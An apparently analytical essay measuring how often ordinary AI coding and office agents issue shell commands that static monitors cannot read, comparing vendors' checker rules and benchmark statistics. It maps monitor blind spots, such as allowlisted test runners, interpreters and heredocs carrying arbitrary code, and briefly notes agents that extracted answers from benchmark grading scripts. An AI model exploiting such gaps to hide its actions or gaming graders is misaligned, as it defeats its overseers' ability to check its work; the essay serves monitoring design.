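# How often ordinary AI agents take actions their monitors cannot read

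## What does it mean that a monitor cannot read an action?

An AI agent combines a language model, which by itself can only produce text, with software that lets it open files, run programs and search the web. Coding agents write and test programs, and operations agents look after servers and databases. Both do much of their work through a shell, a program such as bash that carries out text commands, usually by starting other programs. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison of tool interfaces for office tasks, describes the most capable models as trained to use bash "as a native action language". The coding agent mini-SWE-agent gives its model bash as its only tool.

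A monitor can examine the text of a shell command before the command runs, and block it if necessary. Many oversight systems for agents work this way. They struggle with commands whose effects can't be determined from their text, and agents doing legitimate work write such commands too. How often they do so largely determines how much a strict monitor burdens its users.

### From the model's request to the shell

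*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools it may use. The model replies either with a message for the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

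Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what Claude Code, the company's coding agent, might do when a user types "fix the failing tests": run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, open them, edit them and run the tests again. Some of these steps can go through typed tools, which are fixed functions with named arguments (open this file, replace this line), but running the tests takes a shell command.

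The model's reply is only a request to the harness. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats everything the model writes as untrusted until the harness decides what to do with it, which is when a monitor checks it.

Harnesses combine several kinds of check. A static checker evaluates a command from its text alone, before it runs. It usually uses an allowlist, a list of commands or command beginnings (such as `git log`) that may run without approval. A model reviewer is a second language model that examines the proposed action, often along with part of the conversation, and approves or blocks it. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the running command can reach, whatever its text. A sandbox therefore doesn't need to interpret the text, but its limits apply equally to sensible and foolish commands because, as Joshi points out, a sandbox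 profile matches paths and operations, not intent.

### Where the text falls short

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the bash manual, lists the fixed order in which bash processes a command. Bash breaks the text into words and operators, parses these into commands, and only then performs expansions, replacing variables with their values and wildcards with matching file names. A static checker can repeat the parsing but cannot reliably repeat the expansions, because they depend on the state of the machine when the command runs.

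A checker cannot parse some commands because they contain a mistake, use syntax that its developers left out, or are too long. Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command. Anthropic's documentation mentions `npm test &&`, which has nothing after the operator, and commands of more than 10,000 characters, which always require approval.

Other commands parse correctly but contain parts whose values are determined only when the shell runs them. Such a part may be a variable (`$DIR`), a wildcard (`*.log`) or a substitution, in which the output of one command becomes part of another. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes this expansion as part of both the shell's power and its danger. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a games platform. The script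 stored the path of its own folder in the variable `STEAMROOT` and later ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` to delete everything in that folder. When someone started the script from inside its own folder, the variable was empty, and the same line deleted every file on the machine that the user had permission to delete.

Wildcards can cause similar surprises. The shell replaces `*` with the names of the files present, and if one is named `-delete`, the search program `find` treats that name as an instruction. The same problem arises when the reviewer is a model. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's reviewer blocks a forced recursive deletion when its target is a variable that isn't set in the part of the conversation the reviewer sees. The block clears once the agent writes out the actual path.

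Other commands are fully spelled out but still don't show what they will do. `python3 fix.py`, `pytest` and `make` are short and easy to parse, but each starts a program whose behaviour depends on other files (a script, a test suite, a set of build instructions) that the agent may have written a minute earlier. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, list this opacity among the main obstacles to checking shell programs in advance, since the commands come from different developers, in any language, and often as compiled binaries.

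This opacity limits what rules can control. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids access to a certain file does not stop a Python script from opening the file itself. When a user switches to the model reviewer, the harness drops any rule that lets an interpreter such as `python` or `node` run freely, because, as Anthropic's engineers explain, such a rule permits arbitrary code. Even `git status` can be opaque, because, as Joshi warns, a repository can make a "read-only" version-control command run a program of its own.

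Commands like `make` are easy to undercount because nothing in their text shows that they are opaque, unlike a parsing error or a dollar sign. To catch them, a checker needs a list of programs whose behaviour its developers could predict, and must treat every other program as unknown.

### One task in four forms

Suppose an agent wants to know how many tests failed, and the file `test.log`, the only log in the folder, has one line containing the word FAILED for each of them. Any of these commands will print the number:

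```
grep -c FAILED test.log
grep FAILED test.log | wc -l
for f in *.log; do grep -c FAILED "$f"; done
python3 -c "print(sum('FAILED' in line for line in open('test.log')))"
```

The single `grep` command contains the details a checker needs: the program, which searches text; the option, which makes the program return a count; and the one file the program will open. But the checker's developers must have already recorded that `grep` only reads.

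The pipe passes the matching lines to `wc -l`, which counts them. A checker that can split the text at the `|` sign gets two commands of the same easy kind, and it can approve the whole if it would approve each half. If a checker only compares the beginning of the text with an allowlist, it should not approve any pipe, because anything could follow the part it matched.

In the loop, the text no longer names the files or shows how many times `grep` will run, because the shell fills in the names when it looks in the folder. A checker could still approve the loop because `grep` doesn't change the files it opens, provided that every log in the folder is fit for the agent to see. Codex is more cautious. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the guide to Codex's command rules, the harness doesn't try to interpret a script that contains a loop, a variable or a wildcard, and instead applies its rules to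 the whole script as a single item.

A shell parser splits the Python version into one program, one option and one string. The string is a whole program that anyone who knows Python could read, but a checker that parses only shell can no more tell what it does than it could from the name of a script. A string that deleted the folder would parse the same way. A checker with a Python parser would recover some of the meaning, though Python programs depend on run-time values too.

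All four commands do the same harmless thing, and they differ only in how much a given checker can establish about what they do. Whether an action is "unreadable" therefore always depends on the checker as well as the action.

### Allow, refuse, cannot tell

A static checker needs three verdicts: allow, refuse and cannot tell. Joshi gives the reason why two will not do. To approve a command safely, a checker needs an exact reading of it. To refuse dangerous commands reliably, it needs a broad reading that catches anything suspicious. One reading cannot be both exact and broad, so some commands will be too obscure to approve without being recognisably dangerous. The two standard policies treat these commands differently and agree on everything else:

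| Checker's verdict | Deny-by-default | Ask-by-default |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The command runs | The command runs |
| Refuse | The harness blocks it | The harness blocks it |
| Cannot tell | The harness blocks it | The command waits for a person |

Claude Code offers both policies. In Manual mode, the harness prompts the user when it cannot clear a command. In dontAsk mode, which Anthropic suggests for automated pipelines, it denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, which covers permissions for its Copilot agent software, also prescribes denial when the parser cannot identify a command.

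The difference disappears when nobody is there to answer. A question to an absent user would wait forever, so Joshi would have an unwatched turn, such as a scheduled overnight job, immediately refuse any command that would otherwise require asking the user. A harness can also send undecided commands to a model reviewer, as Claude Code now does by default in interactive sessions. In that case, the static checker still returns "cannot tell", and a different monitor makes the decision.

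Prompts and refusals are a poor proxy for unreadable commands. Manual mode also prompts the user before running `mkdir build` because no rule allows it, even though its effect is clear. An allowlist entry for `npm test` lets that command run without a prompt, even though the checker has no information about what the tests do.

### The unreadable rate and its denominator

The unreadable rate is the share of harmless actions whose effect a given static checker cannot determine:

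unreadable rate = unreadable harmless actions ÷ all harmless actions

Under deny-by-default, the monitor raises a false alarm for every harmless action it cannot read, unless somebody has allowed that action by name. It also raises false alarms for readable harmless actions that are missing from the allowlist.

The rate of unreadable actions depends on whether "actions" means shell calls or all tool calls. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmless tool calls in a session, 40 of them to the shell, and a monitor cannot read 10 of those shell calls. The rate is 25% of shell calls and 10% of all tool calls. If the developers then add typed tools for opening and searching files, and these replace 20 of the readable shell calls, the unreadable share of shell calls rises to 50%. The share of all tool calls stays at 10%, and the agent's work is no harder to read than before. The two rates are the same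 for an agent that has only bash, but comparing agents with different sets of tools by shell calls alone can be badly misleading.

The third denominator is sessions. It usually gives a much higher figure, because a session counts if it contains even one unreadable command. If each shell call has a probability *p* of being unreadable, independently of the others, a session with *n* shell calls contains at least one unreadable call with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 87% for 40 calls at 5% each, or for 200 calls at 1% each. Real commands are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has written one inline program will often write another. For the same average rate, this clustering lowers the share of affected sessions. The per-session figure is still more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight, because a single refusal may stop the job.

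Even a single shell call can contain one command or many, so the rate of unreadable calls depends on how the agent groups its commands. If one of ten commands is unreadable, the rate is 10% when the agent sends each command in its own call and 100% when it joins all ten into one.

### Unreadable commands and dangerous ones

No shell parser can work out what the harmless Python line above does, while a command that is easy to parse can be disastrous. OpenAI's example of a command that Codex can interpret is `git add . && rm -rf /`. The harness correctly splits it into two parts, the second of which tries to delete everything on the machine. `terraform destroy` is also easy to read, and it deletes the cloud servers that the tool Terraform manages. GitHub therefore warns developers not to treat its parser's output as proof that a command is safe.

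Some readable commands are harmful only in certain circumstances. For example, `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes, which matters only if there are any. Claude Code therefore runs `git status` first and shows the result to its model reviewer.

How many harmless commands a checker leaves undecided depends partly on how deeply it analyses them. ShellCheck, the standard tool for finding mistakes in shell scripts, looks for patterns in the text and still warns about a corrected Steam updater that can no longer delete the whole disk. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues built SaSh, which simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values and uses short specifications of what external commands do to files. SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs in 61 faulty scripts, while ShellCheck found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the corrected versions.

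SaSh gets this result partly by making the optimistic assumptions that commands generally succeed and that nobody has arranged the inputs to cause harm. Without them, the researchers write, it would have to warn about the vast majority of practical uses of `rm`. These assumptions are reasonable for a tool that finds accidental bugs, but a monitor that has to allow for a misbehaving agent mostly can't make them, so it will probably leave more harmless commands undecided than SaSh does.

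## Which commands can static checkers read?

Four large vendors have published the rules their coding agents use to read shell commands. These differ enough that the same harmless loop passes one vendor's checker but not another's. This section starts with Codex because its documentation states exactly the limits of what its checker can read.

### How Codex splits a script

A Codex user writes rules that assign a decision to commands with a given beginning. `allow` lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without asking, `prompt` asks the user every time, and `forbidden` blocks the command. When several rules match, the strictest decision applies. Codex compares the words in order. In one of OpenAI's examples, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, covers `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`. The second command also only displays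 a proposed change, but the rule doesn't match it because `--repo openai/codex` comes between `pr` and `view`.

This comparison needs a list of words, whereas an agent often hands over a whole script for bash to run. Codex deals with such a script as follows:

1. It checks whether the script is a linear chain of plain words, joined only by `&&` (run the next command if this one succeeded), `||` (run it if this one failed), `;` (run it regardless) or `|` (feed it this one's output).
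2. If so, a parser splits the chain into separate commands. Codex applies the user's rules to each of them, and the strictest result decides for the whole script.
3. If the script contains anything more advanced, such as a redirection (`>`, which sends output to a file), a substitution, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex leaves it in one piece. The rules then apply to a single item, which consists of `bash -lc` and the full text of the script.

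A rule for `grep` can't match an item that Codex has left whole, because the item begins with `bash`.

Suppose a user has allowed three commands: `grep`, which searches text, `wc`, which counts lines, and `pytest`, which runs the tests of a Python project. Five harmless commands then fare like this:

| Command | How Codex reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -c TODO app.py && wc -l app.py` | Two commands | Allowed, since each matches a rule |
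| `grep TODO app.py > todo.txt` | One uninterpreted script, because of `>` | No rule matches |
| `wc -l *.py` | One uninterpreted script, because of `*` | No rule matches |
| `for f in app.py db.py; do wc -l "$f"; done` | One uninterpreted script, because of the loop and the variable | No rule matches |
| `pytest -q` | One command | Allowed |

If the folder holds only `app.py` and `db.py`, the third command does exactly what `wc -l app.py db.py` would do. Codex would allow the version that names the files, but the shorthand stops it from allowing the third command. Yet it allows `pytest -q`, the only one of the five commands whose effect nobody could work out from the text.

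An unmatched command may still run. OpenAI describes two layers of control on a user's own machine: a sandbox, which typically confines commands to the project folder, and an approval policy, which settles when Codex has to ask. The three unmatched commands all stay inside the project, so the sandbox can contain them without anybody having read them. A deny-by-default monitor with the same reading rules and no sandbox would refuse all three. (I chose the five to exercise the rules, so three in five is no estimate of anything.)

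The boundary also moves as OpenAI's developers edit the code. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) changed the current version of Codex to approve chains of known safe commands, which an older version could already do. Codex still rejected `ls || (pwd && echo hi)` because of the parentheses, which the change's description left for later. In February 2026, OpenAI's developers added an exception for heredocs, the shell syntax that feeds a block of text to a command. Agents use heredocs to pass an entire Python program to `python3` without saving it first. A heredoc is a form of redirection, so under the documented rules Codex should not split a script that contains one into separate commands. viyatb-oai and Hurd (2026) explain in *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix* that a script consisting of one `python3` command with a heredoc now matches a rule that allows `python3`.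 Scripts with several commands around the heredoc still don't match, and neither does anything ambiguous to the parser.

Codex therefore raises fewer prompts than its documentation implies, at least for people who have allowed Python. It does this by checking the command name before the heredoc, and its analysis of the program inside has not improved. Because this behavior depends on the version, any unreadable rate for Codex needs to be reported with a version number.

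### Three other sets of rules

GitHub's parser for its Copilot agent software looks for much less. It splits the text at the same four operators and at line breaks, and takes the first word of each piece as a command name. It skips words like `do` and `then` to reach the command after them, and it finds no name in pieces that begin with words like `for` or `done`. If it finds several names, the user must have allowed every one. If it finds none, the harness denies the call unless a rule spells out the full command. GitHub extracted this specification from its production parser and states that the specification doesn't define a full shell parser.

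The loop from the table shows the difference. Splitting it at the semicolons gives `for f in app.py db.py`, `do wc -l "$f"` and `done`. The first and last pieces yield no command name, and the middle one yields `wc`, which the user has allowed. GitHub's parser doesn't need to resolve `$f` to filenames, because it doesn't check arguments at this stage.

Claude Code's rules examine more of the command. The harness splits a compound command at separators that Anthropic lists, and the whole command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies on its own. A part qualifies if it matches one of the user's rules or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands, which includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `wc` and the read-only forms of `git`. Wildcards are allowed if none of the command's options can write anything, so `wc -l src/*.py` runs unprompted. Wildcards with `find` or `sort` trigger a prompt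 because those commands have options that can write. The harness also removes certain harmless prefixes before matching, so a rule that allows `npm test` also allows `timeout 30 npm test`.

The harness treats a redirection as a file edit. For `grep TODO app.py > todo.txt`, it checks `todo.txt` against the rules for files the agent writes with its editing tool. The user's permission to run `grep` doesn't cover writing to `todo.txt`. This seems to me the most sensible of the four treatments, since an ordinary redirection names the file that will change.

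Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, checks shell commands mostly by prefix. A rule in Google's *Policy engine* can match any shell command that starts with a given string or fits a search pattern. By default, commands that match no rule need the user's approval. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the harness splits chained commands and checks each part separately. Whenever it detects a redirection, it requires confirmation even if a rule matches the command, unless the user has added a setting that permits redirection for that rule. When Gemini CLI runs without a user present, it denies any command that would otherwise need confirmation.

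Here are the same five commands under the three sets of rules, again with `grep`, `wc` and `pytest` allowed:

| Command | GitHub | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands joined by `&&` | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| `grep` with a redirection | Allows | Depends on permission to write `todo.txt` | Asks |
| `wc` with a wildcard | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Loop around `wc` | Allows | Probably allows | Asks |
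| `pytest -q` | Allows | Allows | Allows |

I derived these verdicts from the documentation, and the products may behave differently in detail. I wrote "probably" because Anthropic doesn't state outright what happens to an ordinary loop of read-only commands. It lists loops over a few special variables, such as `PATH`, among the exceptions that prompt for approval, which suggests that other loops need not. Gemini CLI prompts for approval of the loop because none of its three pieces begins with an allowed command.

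GitHub's checker clears all five commands and Codex's clears two. GitHub's returns a verdict more often because it has to establish less about a command first, so the higher count doesn't show that it reads commands better. Nearly every command has a first word, so a developer can push the unreadable rate close to zero by counting a command as readable whenever the checker recognises its name. The approvals then mean correspondingly little. When interpreting a low unreadable rate, it therefore helps to know what the checker had to establish before it counted a command as read.

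### What an exact reading costs

A checker and a shell may interpret the same text differently, in which case the checker has approved something other than what runs.

The second of nine permission rules in Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* is very strict. In any mode that asks for approval, a command may run without it only if the checker reads every character exactly as every supported shell would. All other commands must go to the user. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, fails to meet this rule, so the paper marks it "Open", a label it also uses for unresolved requirements.

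Most of the design choices in applying the rule trade prompts against risk. Developers can define simple commands by listing unsafe syntax, which causes fewer prompts but lets through anything missing from the list. They can instead define a small grammar of permitted forms, such as Codex's "plain words and four operators", and have the harness ask about everything else. They face the same choice with redirections. Asking about every redirection is noisy and, in Joshi's words, "trains people to click yes". Allowing only the most common harmless ones (those that discard output or merge two output streams) causes fewer prompts, but developers then have to read each permitted form exactly.

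A repository can make `git status` run another program, so Joshi would require four conditions before counting that command as read-only, including that the command doesn't also change folders. Claude Code similarly prompts the user when a command moves to a different folder and then runs git there. `cd packages/api && git status` is an ordinary command for an agent to write, so a user will wonder why it triggered a prompt.

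Joshi says the overall drawback is more approval requests for odd but harmless commands, but gives no count, so the paper doesn't show whether a strict reader would trigger them twice a day or twice a minute. The evidence is also narrow, since one developer assessed one harness with no second rater. I mostly conclude that exactness is hard, because the person who wrote down the rule hasn't yet managed to follow it.

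Claude Code follows part of Joshi's advice, which is to read commands strictly when approving them and loosely when refusing them. Shell users can set a variable for a single command by putting the assignment in front of it, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. An allow rule for `npm test` matches this command only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones, while a deny rule matches whatever the variable is. As a result, a harmless command with an unusual variable in front of it triggers a permission prompt.

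### Approving a name approves the code behind it

All four sets of rules allow `pytest -q`. A perfect shell parser would too, because nothing in the syntax shows that the command's effect depends on other files. Pytest finds the project's test files, loads them and runs the functions in them. Those functions are ordinary Python and can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files and contacting other machines. If the agent rewrites them and runs the tests again, the command is still `pytest -q`, so the rule still matches and the user's original approval covers the new code.

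A harness can make it very easy to give a command lasting approval. For example, `npm test` looks up the test command in one of the project's files and runs it. When Claude Code first wants to run `npm test`, the prompt offers an option not to ask again for `npm test *`. According to Anthropic, the harness saves this rule for the whole repository and applies it in future sessions there.

Interpreters such as `python3` and `bash` are the extreme case because they exist to run arbitrary code. A rule that allows `python3` covers every script on the machine and every inline program an agent might write. OpenAI's developers evidently worry about this. Codex can propose a standing rule when it asks for approval, but *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules*, a change to its code, bans it from proposing certain command prefixes, including `python3`, `python3 -c`, `bash`, `bash -lc`, `sh` and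 `git`. The ban only affects suggestions, so a user tired of prompts can still write a rule that allows all Python commands, and Codex will honour it. The documentation of Missy, a small agent project, equates allowing `bash` or `python3` with unrestricted shell access.

The same applies to programs that set up an environment and run another command inside it, such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`. A rule that allows `devbox run *` approves any command after `run`. Anthropic recommends naming the inner command too, as in `devbox run npm test`. This is an improvement, but the inner command here is a test runner, so the rule still doesn't limit what code it runs.

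I don't see how a coding agent could do without such rules. An agent that isn't allowed to run the tests can't find out whether its repair worked, and asking the user each time rarely helps, because the prompt shows the same two words that the checker saw. Without a model reviewer or a sandbox, somebody has to approve the command by name and accept whatever it runs.

### Could a better parser read everything?

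No checker can correctly determine, for every script, whether it will delete the file `notes.txt`. Suppose a script runs a program P, which touches no files, and then deletes `notes.txt`. The script deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so a checker that was right about every such script could also determine whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. The same argument applies to sending an email, or to any other effect one might want to rule out.

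The limit rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but a checker can still be right about simple commands like `grep -c TODO app.py` and return "cannot tell" for anything complicated. To learn how common the complicated cases are in practice, we need a large collection of real scripts that someone has tried to analyse.

Debian is a widely used version of Linux. Many of its software packages come with short scripts that run when a user installs, upgrades or removes the package. These scripts have full control of the machine, and a faulty one can delete files belonging to other packages, so people have long wanted to check them before they run.

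*Solving package dependencies* (2008), which describes a search for packages that overwrite each other's files, notes that exact properties of package scripts are undecidable because their language can express any computation, and that the scripts' effects also depend on the state of the system. The researchers therefore narrowed about 200 million possible pairs of packages down to 102 suspicious ones and installed each pair in an isolated folder tree to check for conflicts, which took two and a half hours in total. *Sources of Inter-package Conflicts in Debian* (2011) likewise looks for ways to catch common kinds of conflict rather than attempting a complete analysis.

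### What defeated the analysis of Debian's scripts

The most thorough attempt I know of is the CoLiS project, which built tools to work out what Debian's scripts do to the file system without running them. Treinen, a member of the project, calls automatic verification of all the scripts "an impossible task" in *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) reports the project's results for 28,814 scripts from 12,592 packages.

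Their tools work in three stages. A parser breaks down the shell text, and a translator turns the result into CoLiS, a small language the researchers designed so that every construct has one exact meaning. An interpreter then steps through the translated script without assuming any particular set of files on the machine, and tracks what must be true of the files before and after each command. The interpreter needs a description of every command the script calls, and the researchers wrote these by hand, option by option, from the published standard and from manuals.

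The parser handled all the syntactically correct scripts, which made up 99.9% of the total, and the translator handled 77% of those. The translator failed mainly on wildcards, some advanced uses of variables and the more complicated redirections. Codex stops reading at much the same features.

Results were worse in the last stage, where Becker and colleagues tested whole scenarios, such as installing a package from scratch or removing it. Each scenario may involve several scripts. Of 113,328 scenarios, the interpreter completed 40%, partly completed 12%, and made no progress on the other 48%. The researchers counted 67,873 failures in total. Of these, 28% involved a script that the translator had rejected, and 71% involved a script that used an unsupported command or an unsupported feature of a supported command.

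Shell syntax caused some of the tools' trouble, but most of it came from missing information about the programs that the scripts call, which better parsers wouldn't have supplied.

The scripts weren't especially difficult to analyze. They average 15 lines, and Debian has a written policy on how they should behave. Becker and colleagues found that only 3,008 of them contain a variable whose value ever changes. About 2,300 contain a `while` loop, and 93% of those loops follow a single pattern. No script uses a function that calls itself. The researchers also simplified the problem, for example by ignoring file permissions and assuming that no other process interferes. The full analysis took half an hour on a machine with 750 gigabytes of memory. A monitor that has to answer before each command runs would have much less time, but also much less to read.

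The 48% and 60% figures are for whole scenarios, not for the individual commands an agent would run. A scenario fails if a single command in it is unsupported, so the rate per command must be far lower. CoLiS also tried to derive the exact relation between the files before and after execution, which is more than a monitor needs. To approve `grep`, a monitor needs only the fact that it reads. Many of the failures could also be fixed by spending more time describing commands.

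Unlike CoLiS, a monitor runs on the machine where the command is about to run. It can check which names in the folder `*.py` matches, although these may change before the command starts. Claude Code already does a little of this when it checks whether a `cd` leads to a different folder before deciding whether to prompt. I expect such checks to reveal much of what wildcards and variables now hide, at least in short commands.

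Static checkers would do little for commands that nobody has described. Debian's scripts call a fairly stable set of system tools, and even there the available descriptions didn't cover every command. A coding agent calls the test suite, build instructions and helper scripts of whatever project it is working on, and writes new programs as it works. No vendor can ship a description of a script that hasn't been written yet. Someone would have to analyse the script itself, in whatever language it uses, and then the programs it calls.

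## How often do ordinary agents write commands a checker cannot read?

Measuring an unreadable rate directly means running a checker on a large collection of harmless agent commands and counting the ones it cannot read. Most of the available evidence is indirect. Researchers have counted pipes, loops and heredocs in agents' shell calls, which gives a minimum unreadable rate for any checker that cannot read commands containing those features. The most detailed counts come from *Is Bash All You Need?*, by Hazel Mak and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University.

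### Two collections of office tasks

Mak and colleagues tested whether agents do office work better with a shell or with typed tools. They ran two models, Anthropic's Opus-4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method).

TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks set in a simulated software company. The agent works with four web services (chat, file storage, code hosting and project tracking), a local folder and 17 simulated coworkers. In one task, it screens CVs from file storage against hiring requirements posted in the chat. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, split evenly among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its agent works mostly on files, for example reviewing a contract or building a valuation in a spreadsheet.

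Each model attempted every task through five tool interfaces, with the same task text and base prompt. In the bash-only interface, the shell is the agent's only tool, so a share of shell calls is also a share of all tool calls. Opus-4.8 made a median of 11 calls per task in TheAgentCompany and 8 in APEX-Agents, while GPT-5.5 made 14 and 7. Each percentage in the next table is therefore based on very roughly 2,000 to 4,000 calls.

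The researchers count a shell call as composed if its text contains a pipe, a logical operator, a substitution, control flow, a heredoc, more than one line, or a non-trivial redirection. With bash alone, 94.3% of calls in TheAgentCompany and 96.5% in APEX-Agents were composed. A checker that could read only one simple command at a time would have to block nearly all of these calls.

The vendors' checkers can all split pipes and logical operators, though, so the composed share says little about them. The breakdown by feature is more useful:

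| Bash-only runs | Composed | Pipe | Logical operator | Control flow | Heredoc | Several lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 91.4% | 56.4% | 51.6% | 23.6% | 9.9% | 51.1% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 97.3% | 51.8% | 50.3% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 93.9% | 32.5% | 48.6% | 58.3% | 16.8% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 99.1% | 38.0% | 11.6% | 77.3% | 82.7% | 83.8% |

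"Control flow" covers loops (`for`, `while`, `until`) and also conditions such as `if` and `case`. The columns overlap, because a single call can have several features. An agent that wants to look at a spreadsheet might write this, for instance:

```
python3 - <<'EOF'
import openpyxl
book = openpyxl.load_workbook("model.xlsx", data_only=True)
for row in book["Forecast"].iter_rows(values_only=True):
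    print(row)
EOF
```

The call spans several lines and contains a heredoc. The word `for` would probably put it in the control-flow column too, although the loop is in the Python program, not the shell.

### A floor for a simple checker

A checker that reads only plain words joined by pipes, semicolons and logical operators cannot read any call that contains a heredoc or control flow. OpenAI documents roughly this kind of checker for Codex.

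Let *C* be the share of calls with control flow and *H* the share with a heredoc. The share with at least one of the two is

*C* + *H* − (share with both).

The table doesn't give the share of calls with both features, but the share with at least one can't be lower than the larger of *C* and *H*. Of every 100 calls that GPT-5.5 made in APEX-Agents, about 83 had a heredoc and 77 had control flow. If all 77 were among the 83, the checker would fail on 83 calls. If the overlap were as small as possible, it would fail on all 100.

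| Bash-only runs | Lowest possible share with either feature | Highest possible share with either feature | Share with a heredoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 23.6% | 33.5% | 9.9% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 64.8% | 33.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 58.3% | 75.1% | 16.8% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% |

The first column shows the minimum share of calls that a checker cannot read. This minimum is about a quarter to a third for work across web services and well over half for document analysis.

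These floors assume that the checker treats a line break like a semicolon. If it refused any command longer than one line, they would rise to 51% for Opus-4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5 in TheAgentCompany, and to 67% and 84% in APEX-Agents. Most of the increase is in TheAgentCompany, so a checker that splits commands at line breaks, as GitHub's does, could avoid many refusals on that kind of work.

### Why there is no useful ceiling

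The second column of figures gives an upper limit on the number of calls that contain a heredoc or control flow. It doesn't give an upper limit on the number of unreadable calls, because the same checker can fail to read a call for other reasons. The table has no column for variables or wildcards. Substitutions and some redirections count towards the composed total but have no column of their own.

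The composed share isn't an upper bound either. This checker can't determine the effect of `wc -l *.csv` or `python3 report.py`, even though neither command is composed. Based on the table alone, the true rate for Opus-4.8 in TheAgentCompany could be anywhere from 24% to 100%.

The share of calls that a checker this strict cannot read is probably well above 24%. The median call in TheAgentCompany joins four commands, and a variable in any one of them makes the whole call unreadable. Agents that work with web services have an obvious use for variables, since they log in once, store the token the service returns and send it with every later request.

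Requests to web services are also hard to classify as readable or unreadable. A `curl` command that posts a message to the company chat can spell out the address and the message in plain words, but the text doesn't show what the receiving machine does with the request. A checker could count the command as readable because it shows the address, or as unreadable because its effect happens on another machine. TheAgentCompany contains many such requests.

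### How well the floor holds up

The counts come from matching patterns in the text of each call, including any program embedded in it, so a control-flow marker doesn't always indicate a shell loop. Mak and colleagues report that most control-flow markers in APEX-Agents disappear once they strip out embedded programs and quoted text. This matters a lot for Opus-4.8, whose floors come from the control-flow column.

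A stray marker's effect on the floor depends on where it appears. In the spreadsheet example, the word `for` is inside a heredoc, so the simple checker couldn't read the call even without that word, and the floor doesn't change.

A marker may instead sit inside a quoted program, as in `python3 -c "for x in ..."`, which a shell parser can split into words but not interpret. Joshi lists inline interpreter code and heredocs fed to a shell among the things that "run more than they show". The definition used here is based on a command's effect, so the call counts as unreadable. It would not count under the narrower test of whether the checker can split the text into words.

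Finally, the marker may be an ordinary English word. Agents in TheAgentCompany send chat messages, and a message such as "thanks for the file" contains `for`. If the patterns matched bare words, the control-flow column includes some of these calls by mistake, which inflates the floor under any definition.

Heredocs make a better check because their marker, `<<`, rarely appears by accident. (Python also uses `<<` to shift bits, but few office tasks need that.) With heredocs alone, the floors are 9.9% for Opus-4.8 and 33.3% for GPT-5.5 in TheAgentCompany, and 16.8% and 82.7% in APEX-Agents. Opus-4.8's floors fall by more than half, while GPT-5.5's stay the same because its heredoc share was already the larger of the two shares.

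So the GPT-5.5 floors are reliable for this kind of checker. The Opus-4.8 floors are better given as ranges, from 10% to 24% in TheAgentCompany and from 17% to 58% in APEX-Agents. The lower ends assume that every control-flow marker outside a heredoc is a false match. The upper end is probably closer to the truth in APEX-Agents, where at least 41% of Opus-4.8's calls had a control-flow marker and no heredoc. Each of those calls contained a real shell loop or condition, a program in quotes, or a false match, and the checker could read only the ones with false matches.

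A more capable checker would have a lower floor, since some heredocs are easy to read. Agents often write files with `cat > notes.txt <<'EOF'`, and the command contains the file's name and full contents. A checker that treats this as a file edit, as Claude Code does with redirections, could judge it easily. A heredoc that feeds a program to `python3` is much harder to judge. The heredoc column doesn't separate the two uses.

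The counts also include every call, although the unreadable rate concerns only harmless ones. During development, some agents took shortcuts, such as extracting answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts. The researchers blocked these shortcuts before the reported runs, so the calls in those runs are probably almost all honest work.

### What changes when agents have other tools

Two of the other interfaces also include a shell. One adds a catalogue of typed tools. The other adds a folder where the agent can save programs and reuse them in later tasks. The next table gives the floor in each case, with the median number of shell calls per task in brackets:

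| | Bash alone | Bash and typed tools | Bash and saved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 23.6% (11) | 19.3% (6) | 23.8% (10) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 33.3% (14) | 32.3% (6) | 27.5% (18) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 58.3% (8) | 61.5% (3) | 42.7% (10) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 82.7% (7) | 97.0% (3) | 53.9% (9) |

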